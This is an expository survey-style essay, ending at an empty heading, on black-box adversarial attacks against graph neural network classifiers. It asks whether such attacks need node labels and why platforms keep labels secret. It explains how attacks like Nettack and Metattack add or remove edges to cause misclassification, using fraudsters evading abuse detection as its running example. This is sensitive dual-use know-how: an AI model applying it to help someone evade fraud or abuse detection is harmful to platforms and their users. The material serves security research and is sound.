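# Do attacks on graph neural networks need node labels? Label-dependent and label-free black-box attacks

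## Node classification, attacks on it, and three meanings of "label"

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for network data, such as accounts linked by friendships or papers linked by citations. For each node (here, an account or a paper), it combines the node's own data with its neighbours' data and outputs a class, for instance "fraudulent" or "normal". Someone can therefore change the output for an account by adding or removing a few links, without altering the account's profile. Researchers have published such attacks since 2018. Many are described as "black-box", which suggests that the attacker knows almost nothing, yet quite a few require the correct classes of some nodes. Real platforms seldom release these classes, so it matters whether an attack needs them. That depends first on what the model does with them.

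### How a graph neural network classifies a node

A graph consists of nodes and edges that link pairs of nodes. For a graph with N nodes, the adjacency matrix A is an N-by-N table with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge links node i to node j, and a 0 otherwise. Each node also has features, a row of numbers that describe it. If a node represents a paper, for example, its features might record which words the paper contains. These rows make up the feature matrix X.

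In node classification, someone knows the classes of a few nodes and wants the model to supply the rest. The few can be very few. Cora, a standard test network, has 2,708 papers on seven topics, with 5,429 citation links between them. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained their model on 20 labelled papers per topic, about 5% of the total. On Pubmed, a citation network with 19,717 papers and three classes, the same rule left them with labels for 0.3% of the nodes. The unlabelled nodes still take part in training, since their features and links go into the model along with everyone else's. Only their classes stay out. (The technical word for this arrangement is "transductive".)

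The model that Kipf and Welling introduced, the graph convolutional network or GCN, is still the usual starting point. With two layers it is a single line:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right)$$

The product $XW^{(0)}$ mixes each node's features using learned weights. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces each node's result with a weighted sum, roughly an average, over the node and its neighbours. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second layer repeats the mixing and summing with weights $W^{(1)}$, so a node's output depends on everything up to two steps away. Softmax then converts each node's row into probabilities, one per class, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

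The matrix $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with two adjustments. Each node gets a link to itself, so that its own features count too, and the link between nodes i and j gets the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$, where $\tilde{d}$ is a node's number of links including the one to itself. A node with many links therefore passes on less along each one. Two layers remain the most common choice, as Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) note in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, because deeper GCNs tend to smooth away the differences between nodes.

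Labels are used only during training, which adjusts $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ to minimise $-\sum_v \ln Z_{v,c_v}$, where the sum runs over the labelled nodes $v$ and $c_v$ is the known class of $v$. After training, the formula uses only the graph, the features and the weights.

Averaging over neighbours works well when linked nodes tend to share a class, which is called homophily. For example, papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. Earlier methods built this assumption into the training objective by penalising different outputs for linked nodes. Kipf and Welling dropped the penalty, arguing that an edge need not mean similarity, but a GCN still benefits from homophily where it exists. An attacker benefits from it too. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) points out that the same network effects that support classification also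 make indirect attacks possible.

This example uses a graph with six nodes, small enough to work through by hand. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and one edge joins node 3 to node 4. Each node has a single feature, which is +1 in the first triangle (class A) and −1 in the second (class B). The classifier uses one round of plain averaging instead of two layers with learned weights. A node's score is the mean feature over itself and its neighbours, and the classifier predicts A if the score is positive and B if it is negative.

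Node 3 has neighbours 1, 2 and 4, so its score is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and it is classified as A. Node 4 scores −0.5 and is classified as B. The other four nodes have neighbours only in their own triangle, so they score +1 or −1. All six classifications are correct, but the two nodes on the bridge have half the margin of the others. In this example, the known classes are used only to decide that a positive score means A, so swapping the two class names would leave every score unchanged.

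### Changing the graph

The first attack on GNNs of this kind was Nettack, which Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) presented in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. It picks a target node and alters a few edges or features so that the model under attack, the victim model, misclassifies the target. The altered nodes need not include the target. For example, a fraudster could use hijacked accounts to change how the model classifies an account he does not control. Other attacks leave the existing graph unchanged and inject new nodes, such as fake accounts. In *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) consider injection more realistic because changing existing nodes requires access to them.

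An evasion attack changes the graph after the victim has finished training, so the weights stay as they were. A poisoning attack changes the graph on which the victim will train, so the weights go wrong as well. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, write both as one problem. The attacker looks for a perturbed graph $\hat{G}$ that makes the victim do as badly as possible on the target nodes, given the weights

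$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(f_\theta(G'))$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with weights θ. For evasion, $G'$ is the clean graph G. For poisoning it is $\hat{G}$.

Researchers disagree about whether evasion or poisoning is the realistic case. Zügner and colleagues think pure evasion is unrealistic, because in the transductive setting the model is retrained on the graph that the attacker has manipulated. Zheng and colleagues disagree and say that most models in service have already finished training. The answer presumably depends on how often a given platform retrains its model.

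Either way the attacker works under a budget Δ, which is usually a cap on the number of edges added or removed:

$$\sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

Here A′ is the adjacency matrix after the attack. Some attacks add conditions. Nettack must also keep the distribution of links per node close to the original, so that the changes do not stand out. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (Wang and Gong, 2019) instead weights each edge by the effort needed to change it, since linking two of the fraudster's own accounts takes less effort than linking to a normal account that the fraudster must first compromise.

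Even if an attacker can change only two edges, there are too many options to try them all. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes where an edge could be added or removed, and about 6.7 trillion ways to choose two of those pairs. To rank the options, attackers commonly train a surrogate model as a stand-in for the victim and use it to estimate how much damage each change would do. They hope that changes that damage the surrogate's predictions will also damage the victim's. Zügner and Günnemann, for instance, use the two-layer GCN without the ReLU, which simplifies it to $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2 X W)$. Such a surrogate trains on labels, and "labels" can mean several different things.

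### Three things called labels

Ground truth for the training nodes is the recorded class of every node the victim model was trained on. Ground truth for the attacked node is the real class of the node that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. The predicted label is the class the model returns when queried about a node, and it may be wrong.

Papers do not always specify which of these meanings they use. The formal statement of Nettack requires the target's old class, "predicted or using some ground truth", and Jin and colleagues use almost the same wording in their general definition. The ambiguity often makes no difference in experiments. For example, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) attacks only nodes that the victim classifies correctly before the attack, so their true and predicted classes are the same.

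In practice, a node's true and predicted labels can differ. Suppose a classifier already labels a fraudulent account as normal. An attacker who has only the predicted label and tries to change it would be helping to get the account caught.

An attacker can also have any one of these pieces of information without the other two. For example, the attacker in Metattack, Zügner and Günnemann's poisoning attack, sees the training labels and all the edges and features. It does not see the victim's architecture, weights or outputs, or the true classes of the test nodes it tries to get misclassified.

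Fraudsters are a natural example of attackers who know only the attacked node's class. Wang and Gong vary whether the attacker knows the victim's parameters, its training set and the complete graph, but in every case the attacker knows which fraudulent accounts or pieces of malware are its own. *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which attacks networks with several types of node, makes a similar assumption. Its attacker knows the true class of every attacked node and the edges directly attached to it, but sees no output from the victim. The attacker trains a surrogate on exactly those classes, so with enough targets, knowledge of the attacked nodes can substitute for a training set.

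In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025), the attacker's only labels are the victim's answers. The attacker owns an unlabelled graph, submits parts of it to the victim and gets back only a class for each node. The aim is to copy the model, but the copy can later serve as a surrogate for other attacks. Some victims return more than a class. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an attacker who receives the victim's confidence from one who receives only the class, and *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022) assumes the attacker sees the victim's raw scores.

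### What "black-box" does and does not settle

One might expect the term "black-box" to fix which of these an attacker has. The tidiest attempt comes from Chang, Rong and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge*, who sort attackers by what they can see:

| Setting | Parameters | Predictions | Labels | Graph and features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
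| White-box | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Practical white-box (grey-box) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Restricted black-box | no | no | no | yes |

They regard the bottom row as the hardest and most practical setting, because an outsider can often get only the input data. They give the example of a credit-scoring system, where users are anonymous and their labels are hard to get. Their own attack, GF-Attack, belongs in that row and uses the graph's spectrum. The table has only one column for labels, so it does not distinguish the training nodes' labels from the attacked node's label, but this makes no difference for the restricted black-box attacker, who has neither.

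Other authors use the same words for other things. When Dai and colleagues wrote of a "restrict black box attack" in 2018, they meant an attacker who may query the victim about some samples and must then attack different ones. In Kohli and Sikdar's *PEANUT* (2026), the restricted black-box attacker reads the victim's final output for every node, which is precisely what Chang and colleagues rule out. Across six definitions, about the only point of agreement is that the victim's parameters are hidden:

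| Source and term | Labels of training nodes | True label of attacked node | Victim's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, black-box | no | not specified | yes |
| Zheng and colleagues, black-box | yes | no | a limited number |
| Chang and colleagues, restricted black-box | no | no | no |
| Kohli and Sikdar, restricted black-box | no | not specified | yes |
| Gao and colleagues, strict black-box | no | yes | no |
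| Ngo and colleagues, black-box | no | no | not specified |

An attacker who has the training labels but cannot see inside the model is thus black-box for Zheng and colleagues and grey-box for Ngo and colleagues. Classifications of Nettack also differ. Chang and colleagues call it practical white-box, Jin and colleagues grey-box, and Kohli and Sikdar white-box, while Zheng and colleagues mark it as both black-box and white-box.

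*Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Sharma, Verma and colleagues, 2021) defines a black-box attacker as one who lacks the model's parameters and can only submit queries, but notes that several attacks called black-box also need ground-truth labels. These labels are often not public. For example, Facebook may tag its users by main interest, but the tags are proprietary. Of the three earlier black-box evasion attacks in the paper's comparison, RL-S2V (Dai and colleagues) and a 2020 attack by Wang and colleagues need labels, while GF-Attack does not.

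RL-S2V uses a label, although it looks as if it runs on queries alone. It learns by trial and error, with a reward of +1 when the victim's output differs from the node's class in the dataset and −1 when it matches.

From here on, "black-box" means only that the attacker cannot see the victim model's parameters or gradients. Any labels or predictions the attacker has are stated separately. "Restricted black-box", as Chang and colleagues use it, means that the attacker has only the graph and the features. A label-dependent attack needs true labels for at least some nodes. A label-free attack uses only the graph and the features, with no true, predicted or guessed classes. Attacks that use the victim's predictions or classes guessed by the attacker (pseudo-labels) fall between the two, because they need no true labels but still need a class for each node.

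## Where labels enter an attack

An attacker can use true classes for five purposes: to define what counts as damage, to train a surrogate, to decide which edges to change, to pick a target, and to check whether the attack worked. Few attacks use them for all five, and some uses are much easier to give up than others. The six-node graph from the previous section illustrates two of the five.

### An attack on six nodes

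Nodes 1 to 3 are in class A and have the feature +1, and nodes 4 to 6 are in class B and have −1. Node 3 scores 0.5, the average of its own feature and those of nodes 1, 2 and 4.

Suppose an attacker knows the true classes of all six nodes, may change three edges, and wants the classifier to get node 3 wrong. Node 3's true class is A, so the attacker needs to make its score negative. The attacker removes the edges 3–1 and 3–2 and adds the edge 3–5. Node 3's score is now the average over nodes 3, 4 and 5, which is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3, so the classifier labels it B. The other five nodes are still classified correctly.

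To find these edges, the attacker can try every change to node 3's links and keep the best:

| Change | New score of node 3 |
|---|---|
| Remove 3–1 | 1/3 |
| Remove 3–2 | 1/3 |
| Remove 3–4 | 1 |
| Add 3–5 | 1/5 |
| Add 3–6 | 1/5 |

Adding edge 3–5 is one of the two best first moves. Removing 3–1 next brings the score to 0, and then removing 3–2 brings it to −1/3. Two changes would not have been enough, because the features of node 3 and its neighbours sum to 2 at the start and each change lowers that sum by at most 1. Two changes could therefore bring the sum only to 0, which is a tie.

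The true class of node 3 sets the direction of the push. An attacker who wrongly believed that node 3 was a B would want a higher score and would start by removing 3–4. That lifts the score to 1 and makes the correct classification safer than before. The classes of the other nodes determine which edges to touch: cut links to the same class, add links to the other one. (In this graph the features give the classes away. Real features are noisier, so the attacker usually needs labels, or a model that learned from labels.)

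### Nettack: a margin and a surrogate

Nettack runs the same kind of search against a real GNN. For a target node $v_0$ with class $c_{old}$, Zügner and colleagues measure damage by a margin, which the attacker tries to make as large as possible:

$$\left(\max_{k \neq c_{old}} \ln p_k\right) - \ln p_{c_{old}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that a model trained on the changed graph assigns to class $k$ for the target. The formula subtracts the log-probability of the old class from that of the most probable other class. If the old class has a probability of 0.7 and the next most probable class has 0.2, the value is ln 0.2 − ln 0.7, or about −1.25. The value is positive when another class is more probable than the old one.

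The attacker cannot compute these probabilities, because the victim is hidden, and retraining a model for every candidate edge would take far too long anyway. So the attacker trains a simplified two-layer GCN once, on the clean graph, and then holds its weights $W$ fixed. The softmax subtracts the same amount from every class's log-probability, so it cancels out of the difference, and the margin becomes

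$$\mathcal{L}_s = \left(\max_{k \neq c_{old}} [\hat{A}^2XW]_{v_0k}\right) - [\hat{A}^2XW]_{v_0c_{old}}$$

Nettack computes this value for each permitted edge change, makes the change with the highest value, and repeats until the budget runs out. It handles changes to node features the same way. Flipping one edge alters only a few entries of $\hat{A}^2$, and Zügner and colleagues derive an update formula that gives the value for each change with little computation.

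Labels enter the attack through $c_{old}$ and $W$. The class $c_{old}$ is a single label, and the attack's definition allows a predicted label in place of the true one. The weights $W$ need more labels, because they encode which features indicate which class, and learning this takes labelled examples of all the classes. In their experiments, Zügner and colleagues labelled 20% of the nodes and used half of those to fit the weights and the other half to decide when to stop training.

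The search over edges looks up the class of only the target node, but every score it computes depends on $W$, the surrogate's weights, which are trained on labels. Jin and colleagues note in their survey that an attacker who wants to train a surrogate needs the labels of the training data and cannot always get them.

With those labels, Nettack cut a GCN's accuracy on the targets from 90% to 1% on Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers. Zügner and colleagues allowed as many changes as the target had links, plus two, and retrained the GCN on the changed graph before measuring its accuracy.

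### Metattack: two levels, two losses

Nettack goes after one node at a time, whereas Metattack tries to lower accuracy across all the unlabelled nodes. Zügner and Günnemann write it as an optimisation with another optimisation inside it:

$$\min_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}_{atk}(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{train}(f_\theta(\hat{G}))$$

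The right part is ordinary training on the changed graph $\hat{G}$ with the true labels of the training nodes. The left part is the attacker's choice among the permitted graphs $\Phi(G)$. Ideally the attacker would choose $\mathcal{L}_{atk}$ to measure errors on the unlabelled nodes, but that requires their true classes, which this attacker does not have. Zügner and Günnemann offer two alternatives.

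Meta-Train sets $\mathcal{L}_{atk} = -\mathcal{L}_{train}$. The attacker looks for a graph on which the trained model fits even its training nodes badly, reasoning that such a model will probably do badly on other nodes too.

Meta-Self sets $\mathcal{L}_{atk} = -\mathcal{L}_{self}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{self} = \mathcal{L}(V_U, \hat{C}_U)$ is the loss on the unlabelled nodes $V_U$, measured against predicted classes $\hat{C}_U$. The name may suggest an attack that supplies its own labels. It does so for one step only:

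1. Train a surrogate on the clean graph with the true labels, and record its predicted class for every unlabelled node.
2. Start a new surrogate from random weights and train it on the current graph, again with the true labels. (The experiments used 100 training steps.)
3. Measure $\mathcal{L}_{self}$ against the predicted classes, and compute how it would respond to a small change in each entry of the adjacency matrix. This calculation runs backwards through the whole of the training in step 2, and its result is called the meta-gradient.
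4. Reverse the sign for pairs that already have an edge, since the only possible change there is a removal. Change the pair with the highest score and return to step 2.

The attack uses the true labels in step 1 and again for every edge the attacker changes. It uses the predicted classes only in step 3, and these come from a model trained on true labels.

The predicted classes turn out to be good enough for their purpose. Zügner and Günnemann also ran a version that used the true classes of the test nodes in the outer loss, which no real attacker of this kind could do. They let each version change 5% of the edges and measured how often a GCN then misclassified the unlabelled nodes:

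| Network | Clean graph | Meta-Train | Meta-Self | True test classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.6% | 22.0% | 24.5% | 21.0% |
| Citeseer | 28.5% | 30.3% | 34.6% | 34.2% |
| PolBlogs | 6.4% | 16.3% | 22.5% | 25.6% |

The true test classes gave a stronger attack than the predicted classes only on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs. But every attack in the table trains its surrogate on true labels, so the comparison isn't evidence that an attacker could do without true labels for training.

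The attacker also keeps every training label in an experiment where it sees only part of the graph. Zügner and Günnemann built the visible part by taking all the labelled nodes, 10% of the total, and adding random neighbours until they had 30% of the nodes. On Cora-ML the attack still raised the GCN's misclassification rate from 16.6% to 21.2%, this time with 10% of the edges changed.

### DICE: labels as the whole rule

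*Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, 2016) introduced DICE, short for "disconnect internally, connect externally", as a way for a group to evade algorithms that search a network for communities. These algorithms generally look for sets of nodes with many links inside and few links to the outside, so the group's members spend part of their budget unfriending each other and the rest befriending outsiders. This original version uses no class labels, but the members must know who belongs to the group.

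Researchers on GNN attacks adapted the rule by replacing the group with classes. In the version that Zügner and Günnemann use as a baseline, the attacker randomly chooses whether to add or remove an edge, removes edges only between nodes of the same class, and adds them only between nodes of different classes. This attack uses no surrogate or loss. The attacker needs the true class of every node, including the test nodes, which is more than Metattack requires. But the rule depends only on whether two nodes share a class, so an attacker who could group the nodes correctly without knowing the class names could follow it just as well.

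The attack on the six-node graph follows this rule exactly, and Metattack mostly does too, although the rule isn't built into it. On Cora-ML, 71.4% of Meta-Self's changes added an edge between classes and 15.3% removed an edge within a class. But the rule explains only a little of the damage. With 5% of the edges changed, DICE raised the GCN's misclassification rate on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 18.0%, while Meta-Self raised it to 24.5%. Most of the many cross-class pairs in a network are apparently poor choices, and the surrogate helps the attacker find the good ones.

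### RL-S2V: a label inside the reward

RL-S2V has no surrogate either. An agent changes edges one at a time, and only after the last change does it receive a reward. Through many attempts it learns a function that estimates, for the current graph and each possible edge, what the final reward will be. To avoid comparing all pairs of nodes at every step, the agent chooses one end of the edge first and then the other. Dai and colleagues define the reward as

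$$r(\tilde{G}, c) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } f(\tilde{G}, c) \neq y \\ -1 & \text{if } f(\tilde{G}, c) = y \end{cases}$$

where $f(\tilde{G}, c)$ is the victim's answer for node $c$ on the changed graph.

Later authors disagree on whether this makes RL-S2V label-dependent. Sharma and colleagues list it among the attacks that need labels. Chang and colleagues place it in the restricted black-box setting, where the attacker has neither labels nor predictions. Jin and colleagues introduce it as a query-based method, right after complaining that surrogates need labels. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the reward as positive when the attack changes the target's label, which suggests that the reward compares the victim model's outputs before and after the attack.

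Dai and colleagues define $y$ as the node's label in the dataset, the same label that the victim's training loss uses. If the victim also returns its confidence, they replace the ±1 reward with the victim's loss on the node, which also depends on $y$. Sharma and colleagues are therefore right about the attack as published. RL-S2V doesn't meet the definition of Chang and colleagues, both because it uses the label and because its agent learns from the victim's answers.

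Using the true label $y$ instead of the victim's original prediction changes the reward only when the victim misclassifies a node before the attack, because otherwise the two are the same. When the victim is already wrong, the published reward favors leaving its answer unchanged, while a reward for changing the answer might favor correcting it. The victim was 81% accurate on the Cora nodes used for learning, so the two rewards would differ on roughly one node in five. Replacing $y$ with the victim's original prediction would give an attack that needs queries but no true labels. Dai and colleagues describe their method as requiring only the target classifier's predictions, which fits this variant better than it fits their formula.

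The classification by Chang and colleagues is understandable, because once the agent has finished learning, it can attack new nodes from the graph and features alone. Dai and colleagues tested this on Cora: the agent learned on 1,000 nodes and then deleted a single edge near each of 500 others, without querying the victim about them. Accuracy on the 500 fell from 80.2% to 75.0%, compared with 78.4% for random deletions. Dai and colleagues called this "restrict black box", which probably added to the confusion. Although the final step needs no labels, the learning before it used the true classes of 1,000 nodes, about seven times as many as the 140 on which the victim had trained.

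### Choosing targets and counting successes

The four attacks need labels for different jobs:

| Attack | Training a model | Loss or reward | Rule for choosing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | True labels of training nodes | Target's class, true or predicted | Labels act through the surrogate |
| Metattack, Meta-Train | True labels of training nodes | True labels of training nodes | Labels act through the surrogate |
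| Metattack, Meta-Self | True labels of training nodes | Predicted classes of unlabelled nodes | Labels act through the surrogate |
| DICE | No model | None | True classes of all nodes |
| RL-S2V | Agent learns from the reward | True classes of the nodes used for learning | Labels act through the agent |

The table leaves out the choice of target and the check for success, which are part of the experiment more than the attack. Researchers usually attack only nodes that the victim model classifies correctly. For each split of the data, Zügner and colleagues picked 40 correctly classified test nodes: the 10 that the surrogate classified with the widest margin, the 10 with the narrowest, and 20 at random. They used the true labels again to measure the attack's success.

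Testing an attack only on nodes that the victim model classifies correctly is sensible, because an attack should get no credit for nodes that were already misclassified. But published success rates then apply only to an attacker who can pick out the correctly classified nodes. A real attacker without true labels cannot do this, and will sometimes use the budget on a node that the victim already gets wrong.

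### Knowing which nodes are labelled

A list of training labels tells an attacker the class of each listed node and which nodes the victim trained on. Zhan and Pei (2021) found in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* that Metattack relies heavily on knowing which nodes were used for training.

In an experiment on Cora, when Metattack had changed 20% of the graph's edges, its changes among the training nodes already outnumbered the edges originally there. At 25%, the same was true of edges between a training node and any other node.

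Only the labelled nodes count in the training loss, and a two-layer GCN's prediction for a node depends only on the graph within two steps of it, so an edge far from every labelled node has no influence on the weights. Metattack does most of its harm by corrupting the weights the model learns. Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, trained one set of weights on the clean graph and another on the poisoned graph, and tested each set on both graphs. The clean-graph weights worked almost as well on the poisoned graph as on the clean one, but the poisoned-graph weights did badly even on the clean graph.

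If the attack works by spoiling what the model learns from particular nodes, then learning from different nodes should undo much of it. Zhan and Pei tested this with a simple swap. They had divided Cora into 10% training nodes, 10% validation nodes (which normally serve to tune a model) and 80% test nodes. After Metattack had changed the graph, they trained the GCN on the validation nodes instead:

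| Edges changed | Accuracy, original training nodes | Accuracy, validation nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.6% | 81.2% |
| 20% | 55.9% | 80.5% |

Both columns come from equally poisoned graphs and equally large training sets. At 20% changed edges, the swap recovered almost 25 percentage points. As a defence it has an obvious weakness, since an attacker who expected the swap could aim at the validation nodes. For the question of labels, though, the result is striking: a large part of Metattack's strength depends on knowing who is in the training set. (Zhan and Pei's own attack, which uses no true labels, spreads its changes over the whole graph for this reason.)

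A second experiment more cleanly separates the effect of knowing the classes from that of knowing the training set. Zhan and Pei gave two versions of DICE the true class of every node. One version made its changes anywhere in the graph. The other made 10% of its changes between training nodes and 90% between a training node and some other node. The two did about equally well at small budgets. With 50% of the edges changed, the version that concentrated on training nodes caused a 56% higher misclassification rate. Both versions had the same class information, so the gap comes from knowing the training set.

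An outsider can know a node's label without knowing whether the node was in the training data. If the label is a user's main interest, for example, the outsider might guess it from the user's public posts but not know whether the platform trained on that user.

### The same assumption in newer attacks

Attacks from 2025 and 2026 still depend on true labels, including some whose descriptions suggest otherwise. Blackknife, the attack on networks with several types of node, is described as "query-free, strict black-box". That is accurate about the victim model, but the attacker knows the true class of every target. Gao and colleagues target 10% of the nodes of the main type (papers, films or authors, depending on the dataset).

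The attacker uses those classes to measure the damage as well as to train the surrogate. For each target, the attacker increases the margin $\max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y$, where $z_k$ is the surrogate's raw score for class $k$ and $y$ is the target's true class. This is Nettack's margin, except that $y$ cannot be a predicted class. Each step swaps one of the target's edges for another of the same type, so the target keeps the same number of edges. The evaluation also uses the true classes, because Gao and colleagues count successes only among targets that the victim classified correctly before the attack. On a network of scientific papers, three swaps per target made one of the victim models misclassify 84% of these targets.

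Attackers' knowledge of their own accounts justifies the assumption for the margin, but not for the surrogate, which needs labels from more than one class. Fraudsters who know only that their own accounts are fraudulent have labels from only one class. A surrogate trained on those alone could minimize its loss by predicting "fraudulent" for every account, and would not help the attacker find which edges matter. Blackknife's random targets come from all the classes, and 10% is twice the share of nodes that Kipf and Welling labelled to train their GCN on Cora.

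*Navigating the Black Box* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption. Its attack, ATAG-LLM, targets networks whose nodes carry text, such as products with descriptions. It adds fake nodes with text written by a large language model. The paper calls the setting strict black-box because the attacker has no labels from the victim's training set. The attacker does have true labels for 10% of the test set, roughly 830 books in one dataset and 180 fitness products in the other. The attack never targets these labeled nodes.

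In their preliminary experiment, two earlier injection attacks that rely on surrogates both succeeded much less often when the surrogate was trained on different data from the victim. This gave them a good reason to deny the attacker access to the training set. The result agrees with Zhan and Pei's finding on Metattack, which is a different kind of attack.

ATAG-LLM uses its labels to train a surrogate, and adds the surrogate's own confident predictions as further training labels. But the attacker does not use this surrogate to compute a margin. A separate program estimates from it how important each nearby node is to the classification, and these importances $w_i$ go into a similarity score between the target $o$ and a fake node $a$:

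$$(1-\lambda)\cos(o,a) + \lambda \sum_i w_i \cos(i,a)$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the language-model embeddings of two nodes' texts, and the sum runs over the nodes around the target. The attacker generates several candidate texts and keeps the one with the lowest score, so that the fake node resembles the target and its surroundings as little as possible. Lyu and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which gives the first term nine times the weight of the second. The first term needs no labels and no surrogate. Labels probably matter more in the indirect version, where the fake node is not allowed to link to the target and the attacker uses the importances to choose a neighbour instead.

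## Why platforms' labels are usually out of reach, and when they are not

Sharma and colleagues give Facebook's tags for its users' main interests as an example of proprietary labels, but they cite no source. The available evidence suggests that the example is roughly right. However, a fraudster would care more about whether Facebook has marked an account as fake than about interest tags. Facebook produces these two kinds of label in different ways and at very different cost, and it has different reasons to hide them.

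### Interest categories

Facebook sorted its users by interest. In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked 963 American users to open their "Your ad preferences" page and report what it listed. Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead (2019), in *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, found that 88% had categories there. A third of users had 21 or more, so assigning each user one "main interest" is a simplification. An algorithm compiled the lists from what people posted, liked and shared, and from their visits to other websites that had installed Facebook's tracking code. Advertisers could then choose which categories to target. Such labels presumably cost little to produce, since no human looks at the account, and they are worth a lot to the company.

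Pew's researchers had no access to users' accounts, so they could study the lists only by recruiting users and relying on what they reported. Of those users, 74% did not know the list existed until the survey sent them to it.

An attacker could copy the method. Kipf and Welling trained their GCN on just 140 labelled papers from Cora, so 963 volunteers would be a reasonably large training set for an attacker who also had the graph. But the method would be slow, and it would not reveal a chosen target's categories unless the target volunteered.

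Users often considered the categories wrong. While 59% said the list reflected their interests, 27% said it was not very or not at all accurate. A model that Facebook trains on these categories learns their errors too, so an attacker who wants a surrogate that behaves like that model needs Facebook's record as the ground truth. A friend could probably guess a user's real interests, but those only approximate Facebook's record.

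### Verdicts on abusive accounts

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) gives much more detail about fake and hijacked accounts. It describes a system that Facebook had run for more than two years to catch abusive accounts that earlier checks had missed. The system computes over 20,000 features for each account from the accounts, groups, devices and internet addresses connected to it. Like a GNN, it classifies accounts by their surroundings in the network and needs labels, although it is not a GNN itself (Facebook was still experimenting with those).

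The training data in the paper's evaluation contained these labels:

| Label | Made by | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | Automatic methods | 30 million |
| Compromised | Automatic methods | 780,000 |
| Spam | Automatic methods | 620,000 |
| Scam | Automatic methods | 620,000 |
| Benign | Automatic methods | 260 million |
| Abusive | Human reviewers | 120,000 |
| Benign | Human reviewers | 120,000 |

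The human labels come from specialists who look at hundreds of signals for each account. Xu and colleagues call these labels expensive and slow to collect. Besides providing labels for training, Facebook's reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts every day to measure how much abuse remained.

More than half of Facebook's automatic labels for abusive accounts come from simple rules, such as flagging anyone who sends friend requests too quickly. About a tenth come from waves of scripted attacks that Facebook recognised, and the rest from user reports. Reviewers checked a random sample of the automatic labels and confirmed 90% to 95% of them. A "benign" automatic label means only that Facebook has never taken action against the account.

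Even Facebook lacks carefully checked labels for nearly all of its network. It had more than two billion users, and 240,000 human labels cover about 0.01% of them, compared with 5% in the Cora experiment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) say in *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* that manual annotation is impractical for large graphs. Most nodes in such a graph therefore have no reliable label for an attacker to steal.

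Reviewers pick accounts for the human-labelled training set largely at random, so outsiders can't easily tell which accounts are in it. That uncertainty alone would weaken an attack like Metattack.

### Reasons for keeping labels secret

The most obvious reason to hide fraud verdicts, and the rules behind them, is that abusers adapt. Xu and colleagues give the example of a spam detector that relies on whether an account has posted a link. Once spammers work this out, they put the link inside a photo. Before adopting the new system, Facebook had seen attackers adjust to a new detector within hours.

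Twitter gave a similar reason in 2023, when it published much of its recommendation code. It left out any code that would compromise users' safety and privacy or its ability to protect the platform from bad actors. It also kept the trained models and their training data private, because releasing them would have violated users' privacy, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Twitter suggested that outsiders train the models on simulated data, which is fine for learning how the code works but doesn't give an attacker any real labels.

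Platforms may also withhold labels to avoid revealing how many bots they host. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) points out that they have an incentive to misrepresent this number. While Elon Musk was negotiating to buy Twitter, the company said that bots made up less than 5% of its monetisable users, and Musk said the share was much higher. Nobody outside the company had the data to settle the dispute.

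The law provides only limited access to platforms' labels. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, lets vetted researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. A platform may ask for a request to be changed if access would seriously weaken the security of its service or expose confidential information, particularly trade secrets. Both objections would probably apply to fraud verdicts. The vetting is also meant to exclude people who want labels for an attack.

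Credit risk is the remaining example in this literature. Chang and colleagues claim that its labels are hard to get, which they don't document but which is plausible. A lender has to wait to find out whether a borrower repays, and sometimes loses the money, so the labels are costly as well as private.

In their example, though, fraudsters fool a credit model by building fake connections to users with high credit. The fraudsters must know or at least guess which users have high credit, and a user's credit level is a label. An attack that used no labels at all would have to find the useful connections some other way.

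### What a suspension gives away

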